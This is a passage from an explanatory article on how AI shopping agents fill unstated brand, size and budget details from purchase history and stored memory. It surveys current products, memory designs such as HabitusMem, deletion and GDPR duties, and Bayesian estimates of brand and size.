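# Filling gaps in shopping instructions from purchase history and user memory

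## Gaps in shopping instructions and the records that can fill them

A shopping agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that finds products for a person and in some cases buys them. People tend to talk to these agents as they would to someone they live with, who already knows what they usually buy. If someone says "Order more coffee and a pair of running shoes," a shop would still need to know the brand of coffee, the size of the bag, and whether to send whole beans or coffee ground for a particular machine. It would also need the size, brand and model of the shoes, which may not be for the person typing, and a price the buyer will accept for each item.

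Each of these is a gap, meaning a detail that the purchase needs but the user's instruction leaves out. Filling a gap means supplying that detail from records about the user instead of asking them. In the coffee part of the request, the word "more" suggests doing this because it refers to an earlier order. The shoe part doesn't refer to an earlier order, and the runner may want the same pair again or may be tired of it.

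Google has built products on the idea that records can fill gaps like these. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a Google system that draws on a user's email, photos and past activity. It uses the same example, saying that people who search for "running shoes" usually want the brands and styles they already prefer rather than a list of bestsellers. The paper gives no figures for this, though it seems plausible.

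### What the records contain and who holds them

Order history is the retailer's log of what an account bought, when, and at what price. For the coffee, it is the most direct evidence available. If the log holds six orders of the same two-pound bag of whole beans, the product listing supplies the brand, grind and pack size, and the prices paid give a rough idea of how much the buyer will pay. The log doesn't record why the buyer placed an order, who drank the coffee, or whether the buyer took that bag only because the usual one was out of stock. A logged purchase may also have been returned. Venkatachary lists a tendency to treat a transaction record as a completed action among the known faults of Gemini, Google's assistant. For example, the model may recommend the next book in a series when the user returned the first one a day after buying it.

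A stored profile consists of fields about the user, such as sizes, diet or family members, that the user entered or the system inferred. Amazon's May 2026 announcement of its Alexa for Shopping assistant lists family members, pets, interests and dietary needs among the details that customers can view and update. Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026) describes a preference center where the grocery platform's customers set their choices once and its assistant applies them throughout. A profile is the natural place for a shoe size, but the field doesn't record which purchases it applies to. "Size 9" may be right for the account holder but useless if the shoes are for a teenage son. Values that the system inferred also look the same as ones the user entered, unless the designers mark the difference.

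Persistent memory means the notes or past conversations that an agent keeps from one session to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files, and connected apps such as Gmail, and users can review and correct much of what the system remembers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process, named "dreaming", that picks useful information out of a user's chat history. Memory can hold information that an order log does not, such as a complaint that the last pair of shoes rubbed at the heel, or the news that an espresso machine has replaced the drip one. But a conversation about a product does not show that the user bought it. OpenAI also states that Memory does not retain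 every detail of every conversation, so an agent that finds no objection to a brand in memory cannot conclude that the user never made one.

One company rarely holds all of this. The retailer has the order log and often a profile. An independent assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini has the conversations, plus whatever else the user connects to it. Soper and Day (2025) reported in *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas* that retailers have long guarded purchase histories that outside bots could use to improve shopping. In Modern Retail's *Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own*, Ryan Hamburger, Instacart's chief commercial officer, said "We're not sharing the same level of data with OpenAI" as with the assistant on Instacart's own platform, because the company wants the data to remain a competitive advantage. Soper and Day also reported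 that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said rivals' agents were not very good at tailoring shopping to individuals. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but one would expect this of an agent that has never seen the customer's orders.

An independent assistant that can't see a retailer's records can recover some of the same information from the user's receipts. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) describes bag recommendations based on recent purchases, and troubleshooting that takes the exact device model from purchase receipts. The retailer's records are also incomplete, since they cover only its own sales and would omit shoes bought at a separate running shop. A grocer's assistant may therefore be better placed to fill in the details of a coffee order, while a chatbot that has discussed a runner's sore knee with them may be better placed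 to help choose shoes.

### Why buying forces a decision

An assistant that only recommends products can leave gaps in an instruction for the user to fill before buying. If a user asks for running shoes, it can show ten pairs at different prices and let the user choose. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT focuses more on price if the user specifies a budget of $30, but may focus on other aspects if the user doesn't mention price. OpenAI also advises users to confirm the final price and any size or color options with the merchant.

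An order has to specify exactly what to buy. A language model typically places one through a tool call, a structured request with named fields that the store's software executes. A call that buys coffee needs something like a product identifier, a quantity, a delivery address and a payment method. The identifier belongs to one exact item, such as a 12-ounce bag of ground dark roast, so an instruction to buy "coffee" isn't enough to select one. The agent has to fill the gap, ask the user, or stop.

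Defaults also fill gaps, though they are easy to overlook. Amazon's Buy for Me feature handles the whole purchase of eligible products from other retailers' sites, and Amazon says it uses the customer's primary address and credit card. Those defaults suit the coffee, but the address may be wrong for shoes meant for a nephew in another city.

Shoppers can also fill the gaps in advance. EMARKETER's *Google expands push into agentic shopping with Universal Cart* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for purchases that agents make on a user's behalf. Shoppers can specify their budget and the brands and products they want, and the agent completes the purchase only if it can meet every requirement. This is safer, but it loses the brevity that makes an instruction like "order more coffee" attractive.

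How much records can help depends on how long an answer stays valid. Some details, such as brand, size and general price level, belong to the person and carry over from one purchase to the next, while others apply only to one occasion. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* gives an example that involves both, in which a user needs a coat for an upcoming trip. The assistant could infer preferred brands from what the user buys and where, and take the destination and timing (Chicago in March) from a flight confirmation in Gmail. Several winters of purchases might support the guess about brands, but they would not reveal where or when the user is traveling this time.

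The coffee and the shoes divide in much the same way, with some awkward cases in the middle:

| Gap | How steady the answer is | Where a value may be on record |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee brand | Fairly steady for most people | Order history |
| Grind | Steady until the coffee machine changes | Order history; a remark about the machine in memory |
| Pack size | Steady, except when guests are coming | Order history |
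| Shoe size | Steady for an adult, with some variation between brands | Stored profile; order history |
| Price limit | The usual level is steady, the limit for one purchase less so | Prices paid in the order history; a budget mentioned in memory |
| Recipient | Depends on the request | A default address, which may be the wrong one |

### Assistants that already do this

Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping to US customers in May 2026, combining Rufus, its earlier shopping chatbot, with the voice assistant Alexa+. According to Amazon, a customer can say "add my regular dog treats", and the assistant can search past orders and put the item in the cart, where the customer checks out with a tap. The announcement also gives "my frequently ordered cleaning products" and "my favorite protein bars" as example phrases. Counting past orders is enough to interpret "frequently". Interpreting "regular"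 requires deciding how many orders, over how long, make a habit. "Favorite" describes what the customer likes, and repeat orders are only indirect evidence of that.

The cart gives the customer a chance to catch a mistake, but some ways of ordering have fewer steps. In describing shopping on the Echo Show, its smart display, Amazon gives the example of a cook who is running low on flour and asks Alexa to reorder the usual brand and add it to an upcoming delivery. The flour is then on its way, with no mention of the cook checking what Alexa picked.

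Alexa for Shopping can also act later, through Amazon's Scheduled Actions. A customer can have it add children's snacks to the cart every month, or restock pet food and detergent. One sample prompt asks for a sunscreen if the price falls to $10 and the customer has not bought it in the last two months. In this case the customer has already named the product, so the order history helps determine whether to buy it rather than which product to buy. The assistant either notifies the customer or fills the cart for review. A separate Auto Buy function purchases items at a set price.

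Information also moves both ways between Echo devices and the store. In one of Amazon's examples, a parent brainstorms science fair ideas with Alexa on an Echo, settles on a homemade volcano, and the next day asks the shopping app for supplies for "my science fair project that we talked about." In another, the assistant can identify a customer's dishwasher because the customer once researched detergent pods for it. Inferring a lasting fact about the household from a passing question saves the customer from filling in a form, if the inference is right. Amazon has since let the assistant change more of the customer's account. Tom's Guide's *Amazon just added 100+ new ways to use Alexa for Shopping* reports that customers can now ask it to skip a subscription delivery, change the interval between deliveries or rewrite their delivery instructions.

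Gopuff, which delivers household goods within minutes from its own warehouses, has an assistant that suggests purchases without waiting for an instruction. The assistant, Go, was built with SpaceXAI and launched in June 2026. It prepares a suggested cart when the customer opens the app. Gopuff says that Go uses the time of day, the location, the order history and "real-time indicators", and that returning customers can check out with a single tap. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026), Go can also predict when shoppers are running low on items such as coffee.

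Instacart's Clementine, announced in September 2026, stays closer to the spoken request. It responds to "shop my usuals" or "restock my pantry staples" with a list based on past orders. Uber Eats had offered a similar assistant since February. Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026) describes an assistant that builds a cart from a typed or photographed list, using past orders, and then lets the user change quantities or swap brands.

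Few figures show how well assistants fill these gaps. Instacart reports that orders placed with Clementine exceed its average basket of $115, but higher spending is weak evidence that the assistant chose the right items. Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine* suggests that the orders are larger probably because it is very easy to pay for everything the assistant recommends. If so, some of them may include guesses that nobody checked.

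General-purpose assistants have less order data and more conversation data. OpenAI says ChatGPT considers Memory and custom instructions when it selects products. The company's own example includes a failure, in which a user who once expressed a dislike of clowns may see no clown costumes for their dog, even though they might have been open to one. The shopping research feature that OpenAI launched in November 2025 asks clarifying questions and builds on past conversations and memory. *ChatGPT just borrowed one of Google Shopping's best tricks* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that OpenAI recently moved away from Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT, while adding saved Favorites and reusable photos for trying on clothes. An assistant might also use a list of favorites to fill gaps, though saving an item is a much weaker commitment than buying it.

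OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT's memory has improved but still misses a good deal. Its score for preference adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report. That score describes ChatGPT's memory in general, not the share of purchases it gets right.

Google makes the strongest claims of the three for purchase records. It says that its Personal Intelligence feature can help find a brand of sneakers the user previously bought, without the user having to supply all the context, if they have chosen to connect apps such as Gmail. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) instead describes a shopping mode that surfaces ideas from the creators and communities people already follow, and mentions neither purchase history nor a memory of earlier sessions. Following a running coach on Instagram may hint at a user's taste in shoes, but it doesn't reveal their size.

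### Four ways a record misleads

An accurate record can still lead to a wrong fill, which is a value the user would have rejected if the agent had asked. A stale preference is one that no longer holds. Venkatachary gives the example of a model that suggests an anniversary dinner for a partner the user is no longer with. A gift reflects someone else's taste. In another of Google's examples, a model sees a receipt for heavy metal tickets and suggests concerts to a user who bought them for a brother's birthday. A shared account is one retail account through which several people buy or one person buys for several, so the dark roast in the log may be what a flatmate drinks. A one-off purchase serves a single occasion or need, like a five-pound bag of ground coffee ordered for a party of twenty.

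## Recording purchases and statements so that they can be used and corrected

An agent is more likely to avoid these mistakes if it records why the user bought something and how long the user meant the choice to last. Suppose a customer who normally drinks dairy milk has a friend staying, and tells a grocery agent to add "two litres of oat milk, this delivery only." The purchase will look like any other in the order history, because the words "this delivery only" appear only in the conversation.

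An agent that can see the conversation can store it in five common ways. The table shows what each might keep after the oat milk order. The missing details matter when the customer next asks just for milk.

| Way of keeping the record | What it might hold | Main cost | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, which the model rereads at every request (full-history prompting) | The whole exchange, word for word | Reading the entire history each time | Nothing in storage, but the model may overlook the time limit |
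| Retrieval of similar passages | The whole exchange, of which the model sees a few passages | A search at each request | The time limit, if it sits in a separate message |
| Extracted facts | "Ordered two litres of oat milk" | Model calls to process new messages | Whatever the extractor left out |
| A summary that the agent rewrites | "Buys dairy and plant milk" | A model call for each rewrite | Exact quantities, dates and limits |
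| Belief records | The order, its source, the scope "this delivery only" and a status | A model call for each new request | Whatever the model that writes the records misreads or never sees |

### What the simpler designs cost and lose

Putting the full history in the prompt keeps the most detail. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared this approach with Mem0, an open-source system that extracts short facts from conversations and searches them later. On LongMemEval, a test whose conversations average about 101,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the extracted facts. The gap was about as wide on LoCoMo, which uses shorter conversations, but smaller on PersonaMem-v2, which asks about stable personal attributes and preferences (69.8% against 62.5%).

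Mem0 had compressed the long conversations by about 35 to 1, and the failures involved details lost in the process. One user mentioned going to yoga twice a week and later three times, but the memory kept only the earlier figure. Another user visited two museums, and the memory recorded an interest in "art-themed day trips" without the dates. A grocery agent that loses details this way could easily record the oat milk without the time limit.

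Using the full history is cheaper at first. By Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's figures, one question costs $0.027 with the full history and $0.045 with extracted facts, because extraction must be done before the first answer. The total costs are equal at about ten questions, and after twenty the extracted facts cost 26% less. This assumes that the model's provider gives a 90% discount when it processes the same history again soon afterwards. Someone who buys groceries once a week may not get that discount. At full price for every reading, extraction would be cheaper by the second request ($0.046 against $0.053 in total), leaving aside the cost of extracting facts from new conversations.

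A model can also answer incorrectly even when it has the whole history. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 48.2% on LongMemEval with the full history, slightly less than GPT-5-mini scored with Mem0's facts. Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, found something similar with an older model, gpt-4o-mini, which answered 63.0% of the LongMemEval questions correctly from the full history and 66.8% from three well-chosen messages. Using the three messages cost about a twenty-ninth as much.

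A system chooses those messages by retrieval. It converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages on similar subjects get similar numbers, then finds the messages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Storing messages this way cost Sharma and Lall $0.0006 per thousand, against $1.87 for engram v2, an extraction system they had built themselves. On LoCoMo, 59.9% of answers were correct when the system used the three closest messages. Accuracy rose to 77.2% when a second model scored the thirty closest messages for relevance and picked the best, a step called reranking.

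When the answering model read roughly equal amounts of text, it scored 77.0% with reranked messages and 77.5% with engram v2's extracted facts. Sharma and Lall preregistered this comparison, and even their least favorable grading ruled out a deficit of more than 4.7 points for extraction. When the model could read twenty items, extraction scored 82.4% and reranked messages 77.6%. engram v2 keeps a source quote and a period of validity with each fact, which may explain why it loses less than simpler extractors. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for word-for-word passages over extracted records, at 15.9 points on LoCoMo and 22.0 on LongMemEval. In 29.3% of the 58 disagreements that could be diagnosed, the answer was entirely absent from the extracted records.

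Retrieval has two weaknesses that matter for the oat milk request. Sharma and Lall found that the reranker discarded the evidence for 22.7% of questions about time, because a message that only establishes when something happened doesn't look relevant by itself. "Just for this delivery", sent a minute after the oat milk request, is that sort of message. Reranking also reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the answering model correctly declined, from 63.6% with plain similarity search to 54.1%. A shopping agent with the same tendency would fill a gap using a similar record that doesn't contain the answer, when it should have asked the user.

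A summary is short and easy to read, but an order needs exact values. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that worked from a rewritten summary, with four attempts at each simulated delivery, travel and in-store task. The agent completed 61% of the tasks at least once but only 7% on all four attempts. Its results probably varied because it had to reconstruct the customer's choice from the summary each time and sometimes reached a different one.

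Some systems let the agent edit its own stored entries. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, trained an agent with separate tools for adding, updating and deleting long-term memories, and rewarded it for how well it later completed a task. Deleting keeps old information from piling up. But if a customer switches from oat milk to dairy and the agent overwrites the entry, it can't tell which milk to buy when the customer asks to go back to the previous kind.

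### Belief records in HabitusMem

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, propose that memory should hold what the history implies about the user now. They take the name from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term *habitus*, for dispositions that last but remain open to revision. Their system writes each belief on one line with four fields. For the oat milk, the line might read:

`Oat milk, 2 litres | evidence: message 41 | scope: this delivery only | status: active`

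The claim field holds the preference, fact or constraint, including any quantity the order needs. The evidence field points to the claim's source, so that the agent can tell a preference the user has stated many times from a guess based on one purchase. The scope field lists the people, occasions and products the claim applies to, which is meant to stop the agent from adding oat milk needed only this week to next month's order. The status field shows whether the claim is active, superseded by a later one, or retracted because the user asked the agent to stop using it, even though it may still be true.

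The paper's wine example shows what can go wrong without this information. A user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds, an Australian brand, asks for a bottle of wine without naming a brand. Memory systems that pass on pieces of the history supply past purchases and a negative review. Similarity search can return a complaint about a wine in response to a request for wine because it measures closeness of subject rather than approval. The agents that used these pieces ordered the wrong wine or none at all.

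HabitusMem combined the same history into two conclusions: the user likes layered, mid-priced reds and rejects Penfolds. With these conclusions, the agent placed the same order as it did with a correct user profile. The rejection has to be explicit because a list of liked wines gives the agent no reason to avoid a Penfolds red that otherwise fits.

In another case, a woman asked for food for her dog, Bao, without giving a brand, flavor, size or address. HabitusMem supplied records of the brand (ZIWI), the bag size (one kilogram) and her address. The records also listed chicken as the current flavor and beef as one she had already put in her cart. Only beef was in stock. She left the choice to the agent, which ordered the beef and completed the task correctly in all four attempts.

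Lu and colleagues justify the design with a standard formula for updating beliefs. Let $B_{\text{old}}(y)$ be how strongly the assistant believed that the user had preferences $y$. After it observes something new, $o$, its belief that the user now has preferences $x$ is

$$B_{\text{new}}(x) \propto P(o \mid x)\sum_{y} P(x \mid y)\,B_{\text{old}}(y)$$

The sum carries the earlier belief forward while allowing that preferences may have changed. The term before it gives more weight to preferences that make the new observation likely. A regular oat milk drinker would have little reason to add "this delivery only", so the order should barely change the belief that this customer drinks dairy milk.

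The formula describes the user, but which beliefs are worth passing to the agent depends on the request. Suppose the memory has room for one yes-or-no fact and the request will concern one of two unrelated facts. A memory written after the request arrives can always hold the right fact, but Lu and colleagues show that one written beforehand leads to a wrong answer at least a quarter of the time. HabitusMem trains a language model, called the writer, to produce suitable records without calculating any of these probabilities.

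The writer reads the raw history and the current request, then writes records for a separate agent that answers or buys. It writes new records whenever the history or the request changes, so only the raw history is stored long term. This makes corrections easier, because a new statement in the history can change the next set of records without anyone having to find and edit the old ones.

The writer starts as Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, and is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns the format from 1,598 sample memories that a larger model wrote for 799 personas, then trains on 18,529 requests paired with memories that put the relevant preference at the top. The second stage keeps those examples and adds exercises in revising records as new messages arrive, selecting records for a question, and selecting the exact choices and constraints for a transaction.

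### How much the record fields contribute

Lu and colleagues tested the records with two agents, built on Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests used 5,000 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2 and 771 tasks from VitaBench 2.0, a set of simulated shopping, travel and local-service tasks. Each cell below gives the Qwen result first, then the DeepSeek result.

| Memory | PersonaMem-v2 accuracy | VitaBench 2.0 average reward | VitaBench 2.0 tasks completed in all four attempts |
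|---|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem | 53.7% / 48.4% | 0.329 / 0.357 | 13.1% / 12.8% |
| Same training without evidence, scope and status | 52.4% / 46.5% | 0.325 / 0.332 | 17.3% / 13.6% |
| Best score among five other compact memories | 48.9% / 43.8% | 0.314 / 0.317 | 10.0% / 9.3% |
| Full history | 56.9% / 52.7% | 0.338 / 0.312 | 13.0% / 11.0% |
| No memory | 44.6% / 26.6% | 0.090 / 0.083 | 1.8% / 1.3% |

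HabitusMem beat the other compact memories on all three measures and performed nearly as well as the full history, while giving the agent about 1/62 as much text to read. These success rates are still too low for a shopping agent to buy things unsupervised. Even in the better result, the agent failed at least once in four attempts on 87% of the tasks.

The evidence for the fields is weaker. Removing them lowered accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 by one or two points. On VitaBench 2.0, the writer without fields completed fewer tasks in at least one of four attempts, but more tasks in all four, and a customer would notice that consistency in repeat orders. None of the VitaBench differences was statistically significant with the DeepSeek agent. In a separate test that removed the fields only from the last stage of training, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 barely changed with Qwen and fell by about one point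 with DeepSeek.

Most of the gain in answering questions comes from training the writer to use the request. When Lu and colleagues withheld the request from the trained writer, accuracy fell to 40.0% and 33.9%. For shopping tasks, training isn't always necessary. With the Qwen agent, an untrained Qwen3.5-9B that was given the request earned an average reward of 0.341, slightly above the trained writer's 0.329. With the DeepSeek agent, it did much worse than the trained writer, at 0.290 against 0.357. A builder could reasonably try prompting an ordinary model for such records before training one.

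The fields matter more in 90 small tests that Lu and colleagues built to change one detail of a conversation at a time. In ten of these, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with their partner, and then asked about doing something alone. The Qwen agent answered all ten correctly with the full records and seven without the fields. The DeepSeek agent answered only two correctly with the full records, although those records included the right scope.

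Results were even worse for retracted preferences. The writer marked the preference as retracted in all ten cases, but the Qwen agent answered only one correctly and the DeepSeek agent two. Both agents usually used the preference despite its retracted status.

These results also may not carry over to a real shop. The training histories belong to constructed personas, a model wrote many of the target memories, and the preparation process checked their format but not their facts. In VitaBench 2.0, the same model plays the customer and scores the result. Every template for the top record in a training memory gives its scope as "always", so the writer has to learn narrower scopes from other examples.

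Long histories are also a problem because the writer may not read all of them. On PersonaMem-v2, it typically read only about the first 7,100 tokens of a history of nearly 32,000, so it would miss a shopper's latest change of mind. On VitaBench 2.0, Lu and colleagues kept the most recent interactions as well as the earliest, which makes more sense for a shop.

### Marking a withdrawn preference or deleting it

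When a user says "forget that I like oat milk" and the system deletes the memory, the preference can come back. If the order history contains twelve cartons of oat milk, the next model to read it will probably draw the same conclusion and write the entry again. Keeping the entry and marking it "retracted" lets the system check new conclusions against it.

Lu and colleagues give an example from PersonaMem-v2 in which a user says, "Please forget that I love modernist architecture more than colonial styles." The user later asks for buildings to study before a renovation, and three of the four possible answers mention the preference in different words. The agent rejected all three because it knew from a retracted record what to avoid. The memory also held a record that gave only the topic, architecture, but the agent relied on the one that stated the preference.

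The agents mostly ignored retractions in the small tests, so it would be safer to have ordinary software apply them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every version of a memory, tags the active one and leaves deprecated versions out of normal searches. A shop would also need to withhold the orders behind a retracted preference, or the agent could infer the preference from them again.

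Privacy is a reason to delete a record instead of only marking it, because an intruder, a court or another person on the account could still read a marked record. Someone who bought a pregnancy test on a family account, for example, may not want any entry that names it, even a marked one.

Fully deleting a memory also takes more than removing one line. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who tells her assistant a door code. The assistant copies it into a fact, a daily summary and later a profile entry, so deleting her message leaves three copies, besides any in backups. Mem0 wrote the text of deleted memories into a history table. In the paper's largest test, an attacker with every file and the current encryption keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. When each item was encrypted separately and the deleted item's key was destroyed,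 the attacker still recovered 67, because the copies had their own keys.

Ameur and colleagues solve this by deriving each memory's key from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key of Alice's message then makes every copy unreadable, and the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The drawback is that memories unrelated to the door code also become unreadable if the model wrote them while her message was in its context.

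More memories disappear when the model reads more messages at a time. If a memory draws on $f$ messages and users delete a share $p$ of all messages, its probability of surviving is about $(1-p)^f$. When $p$ is 1%, a memory written from four messages survives about 96% of the time, and one written from a hundred about 37%. In the largest test, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of memories written from four-message windows and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. The system can rebuild lost memories from the remaining messages, using one model call for each affected session or window.

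Even this method can't remove information that another message repeats. If someone buys the same item every week, erasing one order does little to hide the habit.

These arguments suggest two separate controls. One would record the user's decision that the agent should stop using a preference. The other would erase the preference and everything derived from it, leaving at most a general instruction such as "don't infer milk preferences from orders before May". A user who says "forget" could mean either, so the agent should ask which.

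### What users can change and what the law requires

Current products offer some of these controls. Amazon lets customers ask Alexa for Shopping what it knows about them and update the answers. But changing "has a dog" in those answers is a separate operation from removing three years of dog food orders, and doing one may not do the other.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tested deletion in three general assistants. ChatGPT users could delete whole conversations or saved memories, but not single messages. When a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, the fact came up again in the next exchange. In Microsoft's Copilot, a user removed a fact from the saved memories, and Copilot replied that it would not retain it. Copilot later referred to the fact anyway because it was still in the chat. Gemini let users delete individual messages, but after one user deleted the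 messages that mentioned Paris, Gemini's earlier replies still revealed the location.

These are single demonstrations, and the companies may have changed their products since, but the results suggest that deleting a memory will not usually delete the order records behind it. ChatGPT and Copilot kept a saved memory separate from the chat it came from, and deleting one left the other. Shops also keep order histories for deliveries, refunds and accounts. If an assistant learned about a purchase from a connected mailbox, the receipt will still be there too.

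Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that hold such records to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends partly on what the company uses it for. For example, "bought two litres of oat milk on 3 March" can be accurate as a sales record while "prefers oat milk", inferred from that sale, is inaccurate as a basis for choosing groceries.

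Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding their own statement. A note that the oat milk was for one delivery seems a good example of such a statement, and a record with a scope field can store it.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. Exceptions include data that the company must keep by law and data needed for legal claims. A shop might therefore have to keep an invoice for tax purposes but erase the preference it inferred from the invoice. Marking the preference as retracted probably wouldn't satisfy a valid erasure request, since the shop would still hold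 it.

### Writing returns, edits and cancellations back into the record

Customers make many corrections through actions, such as changing a quantity in the cart, canceling an order or sending something back. The system should log each of these as a new event linked to the original order and leave the original entry in place. If it deletes a returned pair of shoes from the history, it also loses the information that the size was wrong.

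Each event should affect only the details that it tells the agent something about. A customer who changes two litres of oat milk to one has seen the quantity and rejected it, which is strong evidence about quantity and no evidence against oat milk. Shoes that come back as "too small" tell the agent about the size in that model, while shoes that come back damaged tell it nothing about taste. A cancellation is hard to interpret without a reason, because the delivery may simply have been late. For the shoes, the new record might read:

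`Size 9 too small in this model | evidence: return of order 112, customer's reason | scope: this shoe model | status: active`

The agent should then review any belief that relied on the original order. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* warns that a profile claim can remain active after the evidence for it has gone, and that researchers have not yet established how reliably memory systems update such claims. HabitusMem's results don't answer this question for returns, because Lu and colleagues did not train its writer on what customers did.

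A shopping record also needs information that HabitusMem's four fields don't cover. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list six properties that a designer should track for each stored item. Three are its scope, its source and whether it can change. The others are what entitles it to influence an action, whether it is only evidence or a firm commitment, and whether the system can undo its effects. They point out that a stored preference can silently set a value in a tool call. A guess about milk might be good enough for a suggestion but not for a paid order.

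The log should also record who chose each detail. The customer may have named the brand, approved the agent's visible suggestion, or received a brand the agent filled in silently. If the log records all three the same way, the agent will count its own guesses as evidence of what the customer likes. For example, if a customer doesn't bother to return the wrong oat milk, the agent could order it again on the basis of that purchase.

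## Estimating an unstated brand, size or budget from past orders

Once the log separates the customer's choices from the agent's guesses, the agent can count the choices. How much the counts help depends on the missing detail. If the customer has bought the same coffee six times, the agent has good evidence of which brand to buy next. Six orders of size 9 shoes are weaker evidence of size if the next pair comes from another maker. The prices of these orders don't show the most the customer would have paid.

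### Brand

Suppose a customer has ordered coffee eight times, buying brand A six times and brands B and C once each. Dividing six by eight gives A a 75% chance of being the right choice next time. The trouble with this method is that it gives A 100% after a single order and rules out every brand the customer has never tried. The usual remedy is to add a small imaginary count, called a pseudo-count, to each option before dividing. If $n_b$ is the number of orders for brand $b$, $N$ the total number of orders, $K$ the number of options and $a$ the pseudo-count, the estimate is

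$$P(b)=\frac{n_b+a}{N+Ka}$$

With one pseudo-count for each of A, B, C and "other", brand A has a probability of 7/12, or 58%. B and C get 17% each, and "other" gets 8%. After only one order of A, the same formula gives A 2/5, or 40%, so the customer is still more likely to want something else.

Pseudo-counts are a simple Bayesian prior, meaning they set the agent's estimates before it has any orders. Their size matters most when there are few orders. After a single order, halving each pseudo-count raises the estimate from 40% to 50%, and doubling it lowers the estimate to 33%. A builder can choose the size by hiding each customer's latest order and checking which size best predicts the hidden orders.

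Giving every brand in the shop a full pseudo-count can make the prior outweigh the customer's purchase history. If the shop sells fifty coffees, A's estimated probability falls to 7/58, or 12%, although the customer has bought it six times out of eight. The builder should fix the total weight of the prior first and then divide it among the brands.

Other customers' purchases can help estimate the probability of an outcome that is missing from a record. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Size Recommendation in Fashion* (Guigourès, Ho and colleagues, 2018) does this for returns at Zalando, a European fashion retailer. Its simpler model counts how often customers kept an item, returned it as too small or returned it as too big, and adds one to each count so that an outcome missing from the item's record doesn't get a probability of zero. For a new item with no record, it uses the rates across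 all items. Instead of one, the fuller model adds weighted counts from the same brand and category.

For coffee, the agent could use a total prior weight of four, split among the brands in proportion to their market share. If half of the shop's coffee buyers choose A, one order of A raises the estimated probability that this customer will choose A to 60%. If only 5% choose A, the estimate after one order is 24%. After the eight orders, the two estimates are closer, at 67% and 52%, because the customer's own choices now outweigh the shop's averages.

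Even if the 58% estimate for brand A is well calibrated, an agent that orders A will get the brand wrong in five orders out of twelve. It also has to choose a grind. Suppose five of the six bags of A were whole beans and one was ground. With one pseudo-count for each grind, the chance of whole beans given brand A is 6/8, so the chance that both details are right is 7/12 × 6/8, or about 44%. An agent that checks its confidence in each detail separately could therefore place an order that is more likely to be wrong than right.

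The formula also treats all orders alike, so the agent should first give older ones less weight and leave out gifts.

### Size

The same size label can mean different sizes at different brands. *Recommending Product Sizes to Customers* (Sembium, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with shoes at Amazon, where a Reebok 7 corresponds to 17 cm, a Nike 6 to 16 cm and a Nike 7 to 18 cm. Someone who wears a Reebok 7 therefore falls halfway between two Nike sizes. For clothes, Guigourès and colleagues note that even size tables can vary by up to an inch within a single size, partly because some brands label clothes to flatter the customers they want to attract.

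An agent that counts past sizes as if they were coffee brands will miss this. Sembium and colleagues instead infer a "true size" for each customer and for each size of each product. If $s_i$ is the customer's true size and $t_j$ is the product's, the model computes a score

$$f(s_i,t_j)=w\,(s_i-t_j)$$

where $w$ is a weight that the model learns. A high score means that the customer is too big for the shoe, so the model predicts a return as "too small". A low score predicts "too large", and a score between two learned thresholds predicts a fit.

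The model initially sets each product's true size to its catalogue size. It then finds the customer sizes that best explain which shoes people kept and which they returned, uses those to correct the product sizes, and adjusts the weight and thresholds. It repeats these steps until the values converge. It then recommends the version of the shoe whose true size is closest to the customer's.

Much of the information about a customer's size comes from returns. Suppose a customer kept the Reebok 7 and returned the Nike 6 as too small. A plain count would give one order for each size, but the true-size model would estimate the customer's size as near 17 cm or a little above, making the Nike 7 a better choice than another 6.

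In tests on Amazon shoe data, models that used return reasons and separated the people on an account had 17–21% higher AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks one outcome above another, than simpler methods. The effect on customers in an online experiment was much smaller, with the share of purchases that fitted rising by 0.49%. Many shoppers probably choose an acceptable size without help, so the benefit could be larger for an agent that has to choose alone, but the experiment didn't test that.

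Guigourès and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and predict which size a customer will buy together with what will happen to it. For one person, the predicted size centers on

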